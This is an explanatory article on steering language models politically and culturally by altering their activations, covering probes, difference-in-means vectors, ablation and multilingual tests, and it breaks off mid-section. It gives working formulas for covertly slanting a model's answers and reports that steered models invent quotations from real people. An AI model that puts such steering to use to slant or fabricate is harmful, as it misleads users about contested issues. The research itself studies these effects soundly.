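# Steering language models along political and cultural lines

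## What does it mean to steer a language model politically or culturally?

Steering a language model means changing how it answers the same question. A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that continues whatever text it receives. ChatGPT and its competitors are language models further trained to hold conversations. Steering is political or cultural when it shifts the answers between views that divide people, such as left and right, religious and secular, or traditional and feminist views of women's work.

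In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta, the opening words "Medicare for All would" and let it finish the sentence. (Medicare for All is a proposal to put every American on public health insurance.) The first run promised comprehensive coverage for everybody in a "more equitable and effective" system, and the second predicted "a nightmare for taxpayers." The prompt, which is the text the model receives and continues, was the same both times, but Tam had changed some of the numbers that the model computes on its way to each next word. Tam pushed them toward the pattern typical of tweets by Democratic members of Congress in the first run and by Republican members in the second.

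### How a model writes, and what there is to change

A language model writes one token, which is a word or piece of a word, at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This computation runs through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers for every token, called an activation, and changes it before the next layer uses it. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into probabilities for the next token. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each token's list contains 4,096 numbers at every layer.

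Activations differ for every piece of text, but the weights, about eight billion numbers in this model, stay the same across conversations. The weights determine what each layer does to the list of numbers it receives. Some developers publish their models' weights. Users can download these open-weight models, read the activations at any layer and overwrite them while the model is generating text. Tam chose Llama for that reason. Outside users of a closed model can ordinarily only send and receive text, so they can't read or change the activations.

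Activations are useful for steering because their numbers follow patterns that people can find. The 4,096 numbers mark a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and texts that differ in one property are often separated in that space along roughly the same line, called a direction. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* describes a simple case, in which a single direction captures most of the difference between positive and negative text, with "happy" toward one end and "sad" toward the other. A steering vector is a direction that somebody adds to the activations while the model writes, and the steering strength is the multiple of it that they add.

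The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that important concepts correspond to directions. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, note that researchers often leave it underspecified, and they adopt a falsifiable version. It requires that a linear probe (a simple regression that reads a property from activations) predict the concept accurately and that a more flexible probe do no better. Researchers have not settled why adding the direction changes the text so cleanly, even for concepts that pass this test.

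### Three routes to a different answer

The easiest way to steer a model is to give it instructions. A developer or operator can write a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. A persona prompt is an instruction to answer as a person with stated views or traits. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) found that prompting changed only some of the models' positions, and no technique they tried changed the models' stances on the blockade of Qatar.

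Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on chosen examples. This changes the model's weights, so the effect persists without any instruction in the prompt.

The remaining method, Tam's, changes the activations while the model writes and leaves the prompt and weights unchanged. A user can add a steering vector to an activation or ablate a direction, which means removing the part of the activation that lies along it. Ablation does not guarantee a neutral answer. When Tam ablated the partisan direction, the model still finished the Medicare sentence with "a step back for patient care and physician autonomy."

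A user can combine system prompts, steering vectors and fine-tuning. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) measured how much probability a model gave to answers that showed a chosen behavior in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. For corrigibility, which is willingness to accept correction from people, the average was 0.57 with no intervention. A system prompt raised it to 0.79, a steering vector to 0.83, and the two together to 0.93. Combining a vector with fine-tuning worked less consistently, and the vector added a further shift in both directions for only three of seven behaviors.

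*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of why the effects of prompts and steering vectors combine. On this account, text in the prompt acts like evidence for one way of behaving, while a steering vector changes the odds before any evidence is considered. Each multiplies the odds. Suppose the odds of a conservative answer start at 1 to 9. A prompt that multiplies them by nine makes them even, and a vector that multiplies them by nine again brings them to 9 to 1. If the odds start at 1 to 999, the same vector used alone leaves the probability of a conservative answer below 1 percent. The same vector can therefore change one answer and have no visible effect on another. The account's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities, but the experiments tested personas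 such as the narcissist and the moral nihilist, not partisan ones.

### What makes an axis contested

Steering a model toward fluent sentences or correct sums is uncontroversial in principle. In the slides for their conference talk, Kim and colleagues contrast questions such as the capital of France and the derivative of sin(x) with the question of whether a universal basic income is a good idea. An engineer who improves a model's calculus can check its answers against a standard, but people disagree about which side is right on basic income and about where the middle lies.

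People's disagreement over which end of a political axis is better shows up inside a model. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, computed where 9,493 common English words fell on a liberal–conservative axis and on a good–bad axis in Llama 3.1 8B. With no system prompt, the two placements were unrelated (a correlation of 0.02). After the instruction "Respond as an American liberal Democrat," words nearer the liberal end also fell nearer "good" (0.75). After the matching conservative instruction, words nearer the conservative end did (0.79). The kind–cruel axis stayed close to good–bad under either persona, which is roughly how an uncontested axis differs from a contested one.

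Under the liberal persona, the "collective" end of a collective–individual axis leaned toward "good," but under the conservative persona the axis had almost no relation to good and bad. Opposing personas therefore need not value a contested axis in opposite ways, since one side may care about a distinction that the other finds irrelevant.

When Kozlowski and colleagues gave the same model controversial statements without a system prompt, it tended to endorse liberal positions and challenge conservative ones. The correlation of 0.02 therefore does not show that the model is neutral. How a model arranges common words has to be measured separately from what it writes about abortion or guns.

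The political middle is even harder to define. When Kim and colleagues had essays by three unsteered models rated on a seven-point scale, each model's average fell on the liberal side of the midpoint. That midpoint reflected the judgments of ten American raters (three Democrats, four independents and three Republicans) and of another language model whose ratings closely matched theirs. Raters in Denmark or Egypt might well have put it elsewhere. Kim and colleagues also caution that political balance and fairness differ, since some people want a model to represent the whole spectrum of opinion and others want it to favor views that have had little power behind them.

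Some disputes don't divide into left and right. On issues that set countries with different languages against each other, Alali and colleagues found that models tended to support the side whose language the prompt was in. A user who tests such a model in only one language may mistake its answers for the middle ground. Even within one country's politics, a single axis can conflate separate concepts. Hu, Yang and colleagues raise this objection to studies that score models only from left to right in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*.

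### Stance, slant and accuracy

Steering can change several things in a text at once. One is stance, the position the text takes for or against a stated proposal. The two Medicare completions differ in stance because one favors the plan and the other opposes it.

Slant is a tilt toward one political side, whether or not the text states a position. Tam also asked the model which places in the United States are best to move to, a question that doesn't involve a policy proposal. Steered left, the model listed Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle. Steered right, it listed Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa, and gave low costs as the reason. Slant can also change when stance does not. Both completions of "Repealing Obamacare would" opposed repeal of the 2010 health insurance law, but the left-steered one quoted a Democratic senator and the right-steered one relied on associations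 such as the American Cancer Society. These completions differ more clearly in style than in political side. The second is weak evidence of a rightward slant because medical associations are hardly a conservative authority and American conservatives have mostly wanted repeal.

Factual accuracy is whether the statements are true, and text with any stance can be inaccurate. The model attributed the "nightmare for taxpayers" line to Mo Brooks, a Republican congressman, and included a figure for the tax increase, but Tam could not trace any such statement by Brooks. Left-steered text had the same fault, including a remark about expanding the Supreme Court that the model attributed to Barack Obama. Accurate text can also be slanted. On a $15 minimum wage, the left-steered model cited a study by the Economic Policy Institute on gains for 41 million workers, and the right-steered model cited one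 by the libertarian Cato Institute on costs to families. Even if both studies existed as described, a reader who saw only one would get a partisan picture.

### From word vectors to political directions

The idea of a cultural direction is older than chatbots. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words that occur in similar contexts. When the widely used embedding program word2vec came out in 2013, its creators reported that subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result close to the list for "queen." Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) showed in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* that the same arithmetic on an embedding trained on news articles yields the analogy in their title. In an early attempt to remove bias geometrically, they located a gender direction and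 removed it from words such as "nurse," which have no gender by definition, while keeping the link between "queen" and "female."

Sociologists then used directions to study culture. In *The Geometry of Culture*, Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2018) drew lines through word embeddings from man to woman, rich to poor, black to white and liberal to conservative, and compared the positions of words along these lines with what people said in surveys. "Nurse" and "nanny" fell toward the woman end of the gender line, and "engineer" and "lawyer" toward the man end. Word embeddings don't generate text, however, so there was no output to steer.

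By 2022 researchers had steered text generators by altering their activations with vectors, but finding the vectors took a new computer search each time. *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced activation addition, which needs no search. The method runs the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate," subtracts one set of activations from the other, and adds the difference while the model writes something else. With that vector added, a model given the words "I hate you because" continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." A wedding vector raised the share of texts mentioning weddings from about 2 percent to more than 90 percent.

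The early version of the paper reported that activation addition reduced toxic language more than any other method. The later version, titled *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, reported that it cut toxicity by 20 percent on a standard test, while the best rival method cut it by 29 percent. On a second test, the reductions were 6 percent and 37 percent. Activation addition was attractive because it took almost no effort to try.

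A vector computed from a single pair of prompts is noisy, so Panickssery and colleagues averaged the difference in activations over hundreds of pairs, a method they called contrastive activation addition. Each pair consisted of the same multiple-choice question ending in two different answer letters. The behavior they studied that came closest to politics was sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Some of the sycophancy questions came from a set on political types, though steering politics was not the aim. In the larger of their two models, steering changed sycophancy less than any other behavior they tested.

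In 2025, Kim and colleagues asked three open-weight models to write statements as 552 American politicians and found that the activations predicted how liberally or conservatively each had voted. Shifting the activations along the predictive directions moved the models' essays left or right. To their knowledge, they were the first to look for a linear representation of political perspective. Later, Hu and colleagues looked for directions on several political dimensions, and *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) tried vectors from English text on other languages. Zhang (2025), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, studied how political representations carry over from one task to another.

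All of this work relies to some degree on a direction keeping its meaning across contexts. That should not be taken for granted. In persona experiments, Kozlowski and colleagues found that a single sentence of instruction changed which other concepts the liberal–conservative direction lined up with. They found much the same change in eight models from four families.

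## How is a political direction found in a model and used to change its answers?

Researchers usually find a political direction by collecting texts that differ in their politics, recording the model's activations for them and computing the direction that separates the two sides. They then pick a layer at which to add the direction to the activations or remove it.

### From contrasting texts to a direction

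The choice of texts determines what the direction represents. Tam used tweets labeled by the author's party, and Kim and colleagues used prompts that named politicians with known voting records. Any other difference between the two sets of texts, such as topic or length, can also end up in the direction. Matched pairs reduce this problem. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that subtracting one member of a pair from the other cancels whatever the two share.

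The researcher runs each text through the model and typically saves the activation at the last token, by which point the model has processed the whole text. Each text becomes one list of numbers per layer. The simplest direction to compute from these lists is the difference in means:

v = r − l

Here r is the average activation of the right-leaning texts at one layer, and l is the average for the left-leaning texts. Dividing v by its length gives a unit direction, u. Panickssery and colleagues' method, contrastive activation addition, is based on this calculation.

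The alternative is to train a probe and use its weights as the direction. If every text has a numerical score y, such as a politician's position from liberal to conservative, the probe can be a ridge regression. It finds the weights w that minimize

Σ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + λ|w|²

where xᵢ is the activation for text i. The dot product w·xᵢ multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the results, and this sum is the probe's prediction. The first term penalizes wrong predictions. The second penalizes large weights, which keeps the probe from fitting accidents in the data when there are many numbers per text and few texts. The researcher sets λ, the severity of that penalty.

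If the texts have only two labels, logistic regression is the usual choice:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Training adjusts w and the constant b until the formula gives high probabilities to the correct labels. The boundary between the two sides is where w·x + b = 0, and w is perpendicular to it.

*Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) lists two further families of methods. One finds the main directions in which activations vary, without using labels. The other trains a vector directly to change the output, which takes much more computing.

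A political direction computed in the first layers is weak because those layers contain little beyond the choice of words, while a change made in the last layers has almost no computation left through which to affect the text. Many researchers choose a layer by how well the two kinds of text can be classified there. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) intervenes only at layers where its vector separates them well enough.

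### Adding the direction, or removing it

To steer, the user replaces the activation h with

h′ = h + αu

where α is the steering strength. If u points from left to right, a positive α pushes right and a negative α pushes left. Activations are much longer lists of much larger numbers in some models than in others, so a fixed α can be a shove in one model and a nudge in another. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, therefore scale the push to the length of the activation itself:

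h′ = h + a|h|u

With a = 0.2, the push is 20 percent as long as the activation.

Suppose a layer held only two numbers, which average (3, 1) for right-leaning texts and (1, 1) for left-leaning texts. Subtracting the left average from the right gives (2, 0), and dividing that by its length of 2 gives the unit direction (1, 0). Take an activation of (2, 2), whose first number lies midway between the two averages. Its length is the square root of 2² + 2², or about 2.83, so a push of 20 percent of that length is about 0.57. A rightward push moves the activation to (2.57, 2), and a leftward push moves it to (1.43, 2). The later layers continue from the altered numbers, and the software repeats the change at each token the model writes.

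Ablation uses the same direction but subtracts exactly as much of it as the activation contains:

h′ = h − (h·u)u

In the example h·u is 2, so ablation turns (2, 2) into (0, 2). The midpoint between the two averages is 2 along u, and the average left-leaning text is at 1, so ablation has moved a centrist activation further left than the typical left-leaning text. Ablation sets every text's value along u to zero, but zero need not lie between the two averages.

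Finding a good strength is largely trial and error. Vogels and colleagues point out that a single fixed strength is too weak for some inputs and too strong for others, and that too strong a push moves the activation outside the model's normal range and makes the text incoherent. They instead compute, for each token, the largest push that keeps the activation within the range seen on prompts that show the target behavior. Across six models, this balanced control and fluency better than the other methods they compared, though none of their tests concerned politics.

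### A direction from voting records

Kim and colleagues asked each of three models to generate a statement by a particular politician, and began the model's answer with "In 2019, [name] said that". They did this for the president and the 551 people who held seats in the 116th US Congress (2019 to 2021). They labeled each prompt with the politician's DW-NOMINATE score, which political scientists compute from lawmakers' votes and which runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The models were Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b-instruct and Vicuna-7b, each with about seven billion weights. Vicuna is a further-trained Llama 2, so these are not three independent cases.

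Each of these models has 32 layers with 32 attention heads per layer, or 1,024 heads in total. An attention head gathers information from earlier tokens and feeds it into the layer's result. Kim and colleagues fitted a separate ridge probe to the output of every head, training on half the politicians and testing on the other half, then swapping the halves. The probe on the best single head ordered the unseen politicians with a rank correlation of 0.854 in Llama, 0.846 in Mistral and 0.861 in Vicuna, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. Averaging the predictions from the 32 best heads raised these figures to 0.870, 0.864 and 0.885.

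With so many probes, one might fit any set of labels by luck, so Kim and colleagues shuffled the scores among the politicians and retrained the probes. The best correlation fell to about 0.15. More flexible probes did almost no better than the linear ones in Llama and Vicuna, and slightly worse in Mistral. Political perspective therefore met the test they had adopted for a linear representation.

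However, party alone could account for most of the 0.86 correlation, because the two American parties barely overlap on DW-NOMINATE. If the parties were equal in size and did not overlap at all, a probe that told Republicans from Democrats perfectly but ordered the members of each party at random would still score 0.75. The probes score higher than that, so they probably contain some information about which members are moderates.

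The prompts contained little besides a name, and DW-NOMINATE scores are widely available online, so the models might have memorized them. Kim and colleagues therefore applied the same probes, without retraining, to prompts that named 400 US news outlets. They compared the predictions with ratings from Ad Fontes Media, a company that has politically balanced panels rate articles from left to right. The correlations were 0.798 for Llama, 0.764 for Mistral and 0.720 for Vicuna. This shows that the probes work on more than lawmakers, although a model could also have memorized the reputation of an outlet such as Fox News. For political parties outside the United States, Llama's correlation dropped to 0.531.

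Kim and colleagues also ran the probes on essays while the models were writing them. A passage on a woman's right to make decisions about her own body scored as liberal, and one that described abortion as "the intentional termination of a human life" scored as conservative. They gave these passages as illustrations and left a systematic test for later work.

For steering, they used the probe weights themselves:

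x′ = x + ασw

Here x is the output of one head, w is the vector of weights from that head's probe, and σ measures how much the head's output normally varies. The steering strength α ranged from −30 to 30 in steps of ten, and the experiments changed between 16 and 96 of the most predictive heads at once. There was one essay for each combination of three models, nine policy issues, seven strengths and six numbers of heads, or 1,134 essays in total. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, rated each essay on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative.

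Stronger steering to the right tended to produce more conservative essays in all three models. When the intervention covered at least 64 heads, the correlation between steering strength (α) and the essays' ratings was 0.607 in Llama, 0.396 in Mistral and 0.381 in Vicuna. Squaring these correlations shows that steering strength accounts for roughly 37 percent of the variation in ratings for Llama and about 15 percent for the other two, so it is a poor predictor of any single essay's rating.

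The effect was most reliable on immigration and abortion and weaker on free speech and trust in science. Kim and colleagues suspect this is because people hold a wider range of positions on the first two topics. Some of the steered text was muddled. When steered to the right on same-sex marriage, Llama wrote that all individuals should be able to marry whomever they choose, regardless of gender, and then wrote that marriage should be between a man and a woman.

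Steering also worked on two events that took place after Llama's training data ended, when the prompt supplied the facts. The correlations were 0.479 for the ADVANCE Act, a US law that promotes nuclear power, and 0.470 for a 2023 strike by auto workers, each from 21 essays. In the examples that Kim and colleagues print, steering changes the model's reasons for supporting the nuclear law but not its support. The left-steered essay praises the law for helping communities that environmental damage has hurt, and the right-steered one warns against relying on Russia and China for energy.

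Increasing the steering strength makes the effect more reliable only up to a point. At strengths beyond 30 in either direction, fewer than 40 percent of the essays from each of the three models were coherent. At −50, Mistral kept repeating that people "are not able to work."

### A direction from congressional tweets

Tam argued that votes place a politician on a scale but don't show how partisans talk, which is what a language model has to produce. Tam used 190,491 tweets by sitting members of Congress from September 2016 to February 2023. When shown one tweet at a time and asked for the author's party, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was right 64.4 percent of the time. A much higher score may not be possible, since many tweets, such as the "Happy Festivus" wishes Senator Rand Paul posts every December, have no partisan content.

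Tam then trained a logistic probe on the activations at each layer and scored each probe by its AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen Republican tweet as more Republican than a randomly chosen Democratic one. Guessing yields 0.5, and perfect separation yields 1.

The probes were close to chance in the earliest layers, passed 0.92 by layer 14 and changed little after that. Tam chose to steer at layer 18, where the direction had stabilized and plenty of layers remained for a change to affect the text. Scoring tweets along the probe's direction at that layer gives an AUC of 0.945, or 0.935 on tweets that Tam held out of training. An AUC of 0.945 means the probe misorders about one pair of tweets in 18. The mean difference at the same layer reaches only 0.715, or about two wrong pairs in seven. Holding out tweets guards against memorizing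 individual tweets, but if a member's tweets appear in both the training and held-out sets, that member's habitual phrases can still raise the probe's score.

To see what the direction consists of, Tam trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds each activation from a small number of features, in the hope that people can interpret each feature separately. The autoencoder had 32,768 features and used 64 for each activation. Of the ten features with the most weight in predicting party, five had a recognizable partisan theme. One was active on Republican tweets about the federal tax agency, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy, and another on Democratic tweets about voting rights. Another of the ten was active on combative language from either party, and its 30 strongest examples were split 16 to 14 between the parties.

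Tam tested the direction on 150 prompts, mostly unfinished sentences about contested issues, with pushes of 15 to 30 percent of the activation's length. The results fell into three patterns. In one, stance reversal, pushing left and pushing right led to opposite conclusions, as with Medicare for All and the $15 minimum wage. In another, which Tam calls register shifting, the content stayed similar but the style and vocabulary changed. After "Bernie Sanders represents," the left-steered model wrote of "a champion of the working class" and the right-steered model wrote of "the radical left."

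The third pattern, which Tam considers the most serious, was fabrication. The weakest steering in the study, 15 percent, was enough to produce the Mo Brooks quotation that Tam could not trace. The right-steered sentence about Sanders was framed as a column by the conservative commentator Michael Barone. Left-steered text attributed made-up statements to Anthony Fauci, Rochelle Walensky, two other doctors and a Democratic senator, and right-steered text did the same with the doctors Marc Siegel and Paul Offit.

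Tam concludes that the direction encodes who speaks for which side, but not all of the examples fit this well. Offit is a vaccine scientist and not an obvious spokesman for the American right. The left-steered quotation from Barack Obama calls expanding the Supreme Court a "grave threat" to democracy, although most support for expansion has come from Obama's own party. Tam also does not report how often the unsteered model invents sources. Small language models often do this without steering, and even the ablated model invented a newspaper byline for the law professor Jonathan Turley. The examples therefore show that steered text contains false quotations, but not that steering made them more common.

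Ablation gave uneven results. The sentence about Sanders became a plain biographical note, and the one about the minimum wage mentioned both gains for workers and possible job losses. The Medicare sentence still came out conservative, and Tam found that others still leaned left. Tam offers three compatible explanations. The model's lean may be spread through its weights rather than lie along a single line. Partisanship may take up several dimensions, of which ablation removed one. The later layers may also rebuild the signal from other information. The two-number example suggests a fourth explanation, that zero along Tam's direction may not lie between the parties.

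### How systematic are the shifts?

Tam describes the shifts as "systematic and predictable" and supports this with a set of examples. Tam does not count how many of the 150 prompts had completions that shifted in the expected direction, and did not use raters who were unaware of which push had produced each completion.

The printed examples are also mixed. Of the five on contested issues, three clearly shift in the intended direction. For "Repealing Obamacare would," steering left and steering right both produced opposition to repeal. For "Packing the Supreme Court would be," both completions start by attacking the idea. The left-steered text does so through the invented Obama quotation. The right-steered text sounds more like a Democrat, since it calls court packing "a power grab by Trump" and then argues that a court of 13 justices would be constitutional.

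Tam also printed answers to five everyday questions. On what the American Dream means today, the left-steered answer referred to the writer Ta-Nehisi Coates and the right-steered answer to a podcast from *The Federalist*, a conservative magazine. The answers on where to live differed in a similar way. But on the biggest challenge facing young people, the right-steered answer was about affordable housing and jobs that pay a living wage, themes more often associated with the left. Tam counts the questions about cars and home energy as unaffected. Their answers show no slant in the expected direction, and the right-steered answer about cars recommended a Tesla and a Prius.

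By this reading, about half of the ten printed pairs shift as the method predicts. Ten examples are too few to estimate the rate across all 150 prompts, particularly since authors tend to print their clearer cases. Two completions of the same sentence can also differ by chance, even without steering.

Kim and colleagues have better evidence on this point. They had GPT-4o rate every essay. The prompt they print includes the essay and the scale but not the steering strength, so GPT-4o was in effect rating blind. Its ratings agreed closely with those of ten human raters (0.91), but the human raters saw only 21 essays, all from Llama.

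Neither study reports steering along a random direction. This control matters because any push of this size disturbs a model, and some answers change under almost any disturbance. Sadeghi and Becker included one when they steered three models toward not knowing the answer to factual questions. Among wrong answers that the models had given inconsistently, steering raised the share that became admissions of ignorance by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points. A random direction that disturbed unrelated text equally raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points, so the steering direction had a specific effect. Steering also corrected a few wrong answers (11, 3 and 3 percent, in a small group of questions), which could have been mistaken for an effect of the concept, but the random direction corrected about as many (6, 6 and 9 percent).

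The missing control weakens Kim and colleagues' result less than Tam's. The essays in their study became steadily more conservative from one end of the scale to the other, and simply disturbing the model should not produce a steady trend with opposite effects at opposite ends. A random direction might still happen to lean left or right, and only testing many of them would show how large that lean usually is.

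### Why the best classifier need not steer best

Both studies steered with probe weights rather than the difference in means. That seems sensible because Tam's probe separated the parties far better, although a probe can also score well by picking up information unrelated to politics.

In the earlier example of a layer with two numbers, suppose that the second number records how angry a text is and the first equals partisanship plus anger. Partisanship is 2 for right-leaning texts and 0 for left-leaning ones, and anger averages 1 on both sides, so the average activations are still (3, 1) and (1, 1). An unusually angry left-leaning text, with an anger of 2, has the activation (2, 2). The difference in means uses only the first number, so it places this text in the center. Subtracting the second number from the first removes the anger and gives the text's actual partisanship, 0. The best probe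 therefore has the weights (1, −1) and never makes a mistake.

It works less well as a steering vector. A push of 0.57 along (1, −1) takes (2, 2) to (2.4, 1.6). This is a move of only 0.4 toward the right-leaning average, and it also makes the text calmer, which is unintended. If the politics of the output depend only on movement along the line between the two averages, the push loses almost a third of its effect.

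Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, made and tested this argument for true and false statements. They computed directions from simple claims about which country a city is in, then added them to Llama 2 models that were judging claims about Spanish vocabulary. On their scale, 0 means that adding the direction had no effect, and 1 means that the model accepted false statements as confidently as it normally accepts true ones. In the 13-billion-weight model, the logistic probe's direction scored 0.13 and the difference in means scored 0.77, although the two classified the statements about equally well. In the 70-billion-weight model, their scores were nearly the same, at 0.55 and 0.58.

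Conversely, they found that a direction separating likely from unlikely word endings, in text that made no factual claims, was often poor at detecting truth but still scored 0.70 for steering in the smaller model. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents the concept it is named after. The same problem arises with political vectors.

Sadeghi and Becker compared a whole range of directions given by

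w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹v

where v is the difference in means, Σ records how the activations vary among texts on the same side, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. When λ is small, the formula corrects strongly for that variation and yields something like the (1, −1) of the example. When λ is very large, the correction disappears and w points along v. They set the strength of each push so that all directions disturbed unrelated sentences equally, because otherwise a direction could appear to win just by pushing harder.

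In three models from different families, the best probes classified with AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. But when used to steer toward true answers, the best probe had 21 to 64 percent of the effect of the difference in means. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference in means, and directions between the two did better than either, though most of that advantage shrank or disappeared when the texts used to find the direction matched the texts used for steering. Across ten layers in each model, the best direction for steering was either the same as the best direction for classifying or further toward the difference in means in 59 of 60 cases.

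Tam takes the gap between 0.945 and 0.715 as a sign that the model represents partisanship in several dimensions. That may be right, but the two-number example has the same kind of gap even though partisanship is a single quantity there. The feature for combative language is consistent with this simpler explanation. It had a large weight in predicting party although it occurred about equally in both parties, as one would expect if a probe were using it to correct for anger.

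The choice between logistic and mean-difference directions matters more when the two kinds of text overlap. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared the two directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way. The similarity was at least 0.98 for compassion in both models tested, but only 0.80 for honesty in a Qwen model, where the texts overlapped more. Tweets overlap a great deal along the difference in means, so Tam's two directions probably differ as well.

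A direction can also hold information that the model doesn't use for the behavior being studied. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, a 2026 paper, looked at directions that predict whether a model will abandon its answer. Ablating one with a probe score of 0.632, well above chance, changed nothing. Ablating a direction with a score of 0.778 in another model reduced answer switches by 4.8 percentage points. For the same reason, the shuffled scores in Kim and colleagues' control show that the heads contain political information, but not that the model uses it when it writes.

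Llama's seventh most predictive head, with a correlation of 0.84, is in layer 26. Yet steering Llama only from layer 22 onward had practically no effect on its essays, while steering the earlier layers gave a correlation of 0.540. The number of heads may explain part of this contrast, since changing more heads strengthened the effect and most of the predictive heads are in the middle layers.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) suggests that such failures occur because a steering vector changes the text only if it lines up with the way the model converts activations into token probabilities. Steering toward a continent raised the probability of the target words by 0.77 in a Llama model with eight billion weights, while steering on whether a number is odd or even typically moved it by less than 0.01. The layer where a probe works best is also not always the best layer to steer.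 In one speech-recognition model in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026), a gender probe worked best at layer 9, while steering worked best at layer 23. For speakers' age in another model, the best layers were 13 for the probe and 12 for steering.

Kim and colleagues took their steering method from earlier work on truthfulness. Nguyen and Leng report that this earlier work found probe weights steered much worse than differences in activations. Sadeghi and Becker's results on sentiment suggest that this need not hold for every concept, though they did not test a political one. The correlation of 0.607 in Llama comes from one way of choosing the direction, and a difference in means computed from the same politicians might steer the same essays better.

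## Does steering work for other languages, religion, gender and culture?

A political vector computed from English text also shifts a model's answers in several other languages, although it degrades the output in some of them. Researchers have steered small models along broad cultural axes, such as traditional versus secular values, with partial success. There is little evidence on steering religious belief, and nobody appears to have published a steering vector for attitudes to gender roles.

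### An English vector in other languages

*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* tested seven open-weight models in 14 languages on the Political Compass Test, a public 62-statement questionnaire with well-known weaknesses. The test places respondents on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. The study gave each model every statement with 11 different wordings of the request for an opinion. Larger models usually scored further toward the libertarian left, but often not in Turkish, Slovenian, Polish or Persian.

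The steering experiment covered only Llama 3.1 8B and five of the languages. It computed steering vectors from the difference in mean activations between 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative English texts, and added them at the 256 attention heads (a quarter of the total) where a probe best distinguished the two kinds of text. In English, this moved the model's position in the intended direction under all 11 wordings. The same vectors also shifted answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French. The study plots these shifts but doesn't state their size, so the languages can't be ranked exactly.

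It does count the answers that became unusable, such as refusals and irrelevant text. These are the averages out of 62 at a steering strength of 25:

| Language | No steering | Steered conservative | Steered liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Slovenian | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.1 | 32.8 |
| Romanian | 2.9 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| French | 8.2 | 17.5 | 14.5 |

Steering in the liberal direction made more than half of the Turkish answers unusable, while steering in the conservative direction made almost none unusable. Romanian showed the reverse. At a steering strength of 30, more than half of the Romanian answers were unusable in both directions. The test adds weighted answers to a fixed starting value, so if unusable answers count as zero, they pull the result toward that value regardless of the model's politics. Some of the movement in Turkish and Romanian could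 therefore come from unusable answers. The English and Slovenian results are more reliable, though a model that chose the same option for every statement would also produce no unusable answers.

*Multilingual Political Views* suggests that the differences reflect how much training data each language had. Official support is a poor guide to the results. French is one of the eight languages that Llama 3.1 officially supports, yet the results were far better in Slovenian, which is not.

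Fine-tuning seems to carry over more evenly across languages. In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) used English party manifestos to train two models toward left or right views. They then tested the models in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian on 239 statements from European voting advice applications, websites that match voters with parties. The models' positions shifted almost uniformly in all five languages.

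Before any such training, Weeber and colleagues found that answers differed little between the five languages in the six models that were consistent enough to analyze. Surveys show considerable differences between the publics of European countries, so a model does not answer like an Italian just because it is writing in Italian. *Multilingual Political Views* found many more differences between languages, probably partly because it covered a wider range of languages and did not drop inconsistent models.

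### Aligning the languages first

A steering direction computed from a model's activations for English text may not point the same way in its activations for Urdu. Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026) tried to correct for this in *Bias Beyond Borders*. They used the Political Compass Test in 33 languages, including several with little training data, such as Sindhi, Balochi, Amharic and Zulu. Their study covered 50 countries, from the United States and Germany to Pakistan, Ethiopia and South Africa. They steered two models with seven billion weights each, from Mistral and DeepSeek, to make their answers more neutral.

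For each language, the method rotates the activations so that they line up as closely as possible with the English ones. A rotation changes where the activations point but keeps the distances between them, so the texts keep their positions relative to each other. The method then averages the difference between neutral and slanted activations over all the languages, which gives a single vector for all of them. The strength of the push varies from token to token:

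γ = γₘₐₓ(1 − u)

Here u is the model's uncertainty about the next token. It is 0 when the model is sure and 1 when every token is equally likely, so confident text gets the strongest correction. This assumes that confidence tracks ideology, which Nadeem and colleagues concede may fail. A model can be sure of the next word simply because the grammar allows only one. (As printed, their formulas would push activations away from neutral. This is presumably a sign error, since the scores moved toward zero.)

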